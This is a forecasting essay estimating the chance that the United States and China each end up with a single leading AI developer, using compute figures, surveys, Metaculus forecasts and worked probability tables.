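*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, 2026) finds that the top American companies were 0 to 2 months apart, rather than the predicted 3 to 9. Measurable progress ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff shifts that range to mid-2028 through mid-2030. The delay gives governments more time to arrange a merger, but also gives trailing developers more time to catch up.

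Lifland told AXRP that the scenario has only one American leader because the team started writing in early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and assumed it would stay ahead. By the time they published, the companies looked closer together, but changing the number of leaders would have meant rewriting the whole story. He now expects a close race and thinks the team could have foreseen it. OpenAI's early lead came mostly from using far more compute than anyone else, and other companies then obtained large amounts too.

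If he is right, a single American leader is unlikely unless one company's share of compute jumps, and a government order is one of the few things that could cause that quickly. A close race also makes it harder for a company to build a lead in secret, because companies release their best models sooner. Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, January 2026) explores a world with several competing AI companies.

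The grading covers only 2025, so it leaves out the Chinese merger. The scenario was right about China's chip shortage and close on its position, since the country had about 10 percent of the world's compute and its best developer was about seven months behind. But it was wrong, or at least early, about how Beijing would respond to the shortage. By early December 2026 there was no credible report that a merger had begun, and DeepSeek's planned Huawei chips would give it only 3 percent of China's compute, compared with half for DeepCent's collective in the story.

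### Would one merger cause the other?

Hadshar and Davidson, writing for Forethought, suggest that a Western merger might prompt China to merge its own developers. If China did this faster and more efficiently, the American lead could shrink.

A merger of the leading American developers might put them about five months further ahead of China, which would give Beijing a good reason to respond. China can't buy enough chips to make up the difference, so one of its few options is to pool the chips it has.

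A Chinese merger would put less pressure on Washington. Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 2 million in all of China, so the United States could match a merged Chinese project without merging its own developers. In *AI 2027*, the White House responds to China's centralization mainly with tighter security and contingency plans. American officials might still panic if a merged Chinese developer took the lead.

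There is little evidence so far that either government is imitating the other, partly because neither country has merged its developers. The two governments have taken some similar steps, though. Washington barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and that summer Chinese officials discussed limiting foreign access to China's best models. The timing is consistent with imitation, but Beijing had its own reasons to keep valuable technology at home. The planned American list of "national champions" also resembles the list China began in 2017. Both lists include so many companies that neither would leave a bloc with one developer.

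Misunderstanding could start a chain of mergers, with each government believing it was only catching up with the other when no developers had yet merged. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts see Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon, and its engineers' work inside the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington won't let a company's values override national security. American analysts often think that Chinese developers are already effectively nationalized.

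China might still keep several developers after an American merger. Its officials have a poor record of picking AI champions, and keeping several companies gives them some protection against another wrong choice. A single large site would also be an easier target for sabotage. China's separate companies could also win over foreign customers whom an American merger had cut off.

The space race is a useful precedent. The United States put its Moon programme under one agency, NASA, but the Soviet Union divided its own between rival design bureaus led by Sergei Korolev and Vladimir Chelomei. The Soviet Union never landed anyone on the Moon, which also shows the risk of dividing scarce resources.

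### Working out the probabilities

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the United States consolidates, meaning that it ends up with one leading developer by any route. If it does, China consolidates with a probability of 50 percent, and if it doesn't, with a probability of 20 percent. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. They give:

Both consolidate: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

Only the United States: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

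Only China: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

The chance that exactly one bloc consolidates is therefore 0.26, and the chance that neither does is 0.64. The table shows the results for other inputs.

| Case | US consolidates | China, if the US does | China, if the US doesn't | Both | Exactly one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| China ignores the US | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
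| China nearly always follows | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| China likely to act alone | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| US as likely as not | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The chance that both the United States and China consolidate cannot exceed the chance that the United States does. Someone who gives the United States a 20 percent chance can therefore give the forecast at most 20 percent, even if they are certain that China would follow. Anyone who thinks the forecast is more likely than not must put both the chance that the United States consolidates and the chance that China then follows above 50 percent, for example at 71 percent each.

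The second input can be high even if neither government copies the other. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance of a severe crisis, such as a war over Taiwan. In a crisis each government consolidates with a probability of 80 percent, and otherwise with a probability of 10 percent, and each decides independently. The United States then consolidates 20.5 percent of the time and both do 10.45 percent of the time:

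0.1045 / 0.205 ≈ 0.51

As in the starting example, China would consolidate in about half of the cases where the United States did, but only because the same crisis affected both countries.

For the forecast to come true, there must also be no frontier developer in a third bloc. If the chance of meeting this condition is 95 percent, the forecast's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.095. The condition matters little because a newcomer outside the two blocs would need American chips and a huge amount of money.

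It matters more whether the Chinese developer is close enough to count. An American merger makes a Chinese one more likely but also moves the frontier further away. If a consolidated Chinese developer has a 70 percent chance of being within the limit, the result is:

0.10 × 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 0.07

With a 50 percent chance of American consolidation and a 90 percent chance that China follows, the same calculation gives 0.30.

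### What forecasters expect

Published forecasts cover related questions. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports on a workshop about which kind of project would build the first "AIR-10", its name for a milestone in advanced AI. Assuming the United States gets there first, and by 2035, participants gave an average chance of 34 percent that a government-led project would build and acquire the system. They thought a government-led consortium was the most likely form of such a project (14 percent), followed by a single private contractor (9 percent).

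Using 34 percent for American consolidation raises the chance that both blocs end with one developer from 0.10 to 0.17. The participants were very unsure, though, and their average range of 11 to 61 percent would put that chance anywhere from 0.06 to 0.31. The 34 percent may be too high for this purpose, because a government project might not stop private companies from keeping up. It also leaves out the possibility that a private company pulls far ahead without the government in charge, which would raise the figure.

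In Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), 82 users of the forecasting site put the chance of a takeover before 2029 at 20 percent. They made this estimate before the government's 2026 interventions, which might have raised it. But taking control of one company would leave the others competing, so a merger by the same date must be less likely than a takeover.

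In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report a Council on Foreign Relations survey with 362 responses. Experts placed their forecasts for 2035 on a scale from two or three frontier developers to dozens. Forty-six percent leaned toward two or three and 54 percent toward dozens, with few near the middle. Younger experts were more likely to lean toward two or three, with 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49 doing so, compared with 32 percent of those aged 65 or older.

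The survey only weakly supports the one-per-bloc forecast, because "two or three" could also mean three American companies. Only 39 percent of respondents rated themselves as familiar with AI's technical development, while 73 percent said they were familiar with international relations or global governance. More than 60 percent thought nationalizing a frontier developer would concentrate capability, and 53 percent thought the same of a conflict between the United States and China. The second answer fits the idea that a shared crisis could make both countries consolidate.

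Near-term forecasts have been less extreme. dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023) asked Metaculus users how many frontier developers there would be at the end of 2025. By September 2025, the users' estimate was 5.6, with a range of about four to eight.

Few new American companies are likely to reach the frontier soon. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects the best-equipped of the new laboratories it examined to have about one gigawatt of compute at the end of 2028, a tenth of what OpenAI is planning for its Stargate data centres. It concludes that if transformative AI arrives as early as the established companies expect, one of those companies will build it. But several of them could still be at the frontier together.

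### Other ways it could turn out

Events in 2027 should help to show which outcome is becoming more likely.

| Outcome | What would favour it in 2027 |
|---|---|
| One developer in each bloc | Washington sends competitors' compute to one company, and Beijing gives one developer most of China's new chips |
| Several private developers under close state control | Officials delay or restrict models from several companies, which all keep training their own |
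| One American leader with fast followers | One company stays more than four months ahead through several releases, but others match each model within nine months |
| Many developers under a cap | The United States and China agree on a compute limit and start to inspect each other's data centres |

The United States already looks most like the second outcome. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House asked Anthropic in spring 2026 not to give more customers access to its Mythos model. Officials worried that the model would be misused and that Anthropic didn't have enough compute to serve both the government and more customers. Requests like this can influence who uses a model without stopping anyone else from training one.

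Chinese developers might all be too far behind a single American leader to fall within the limit. In an essay about 2028, Anthropic argues that they stay close only through talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale copying of American models' answers. If so, stricter enforcement could push all of them off the frontier. Anthropic benefits from restrictions on its competitors, but its claim about loopholes fits the evidence on smuggled and rented chips.

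A cap seems the least likely of the four by 2030. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty limiting AGI before then. One reader of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends such a deal, objected that a government worried enough to make one would hardly leave the technology in private hands. If so, a cap could come with a government takeover, and the number of developers would then depend on whether the government kept the companies separate.
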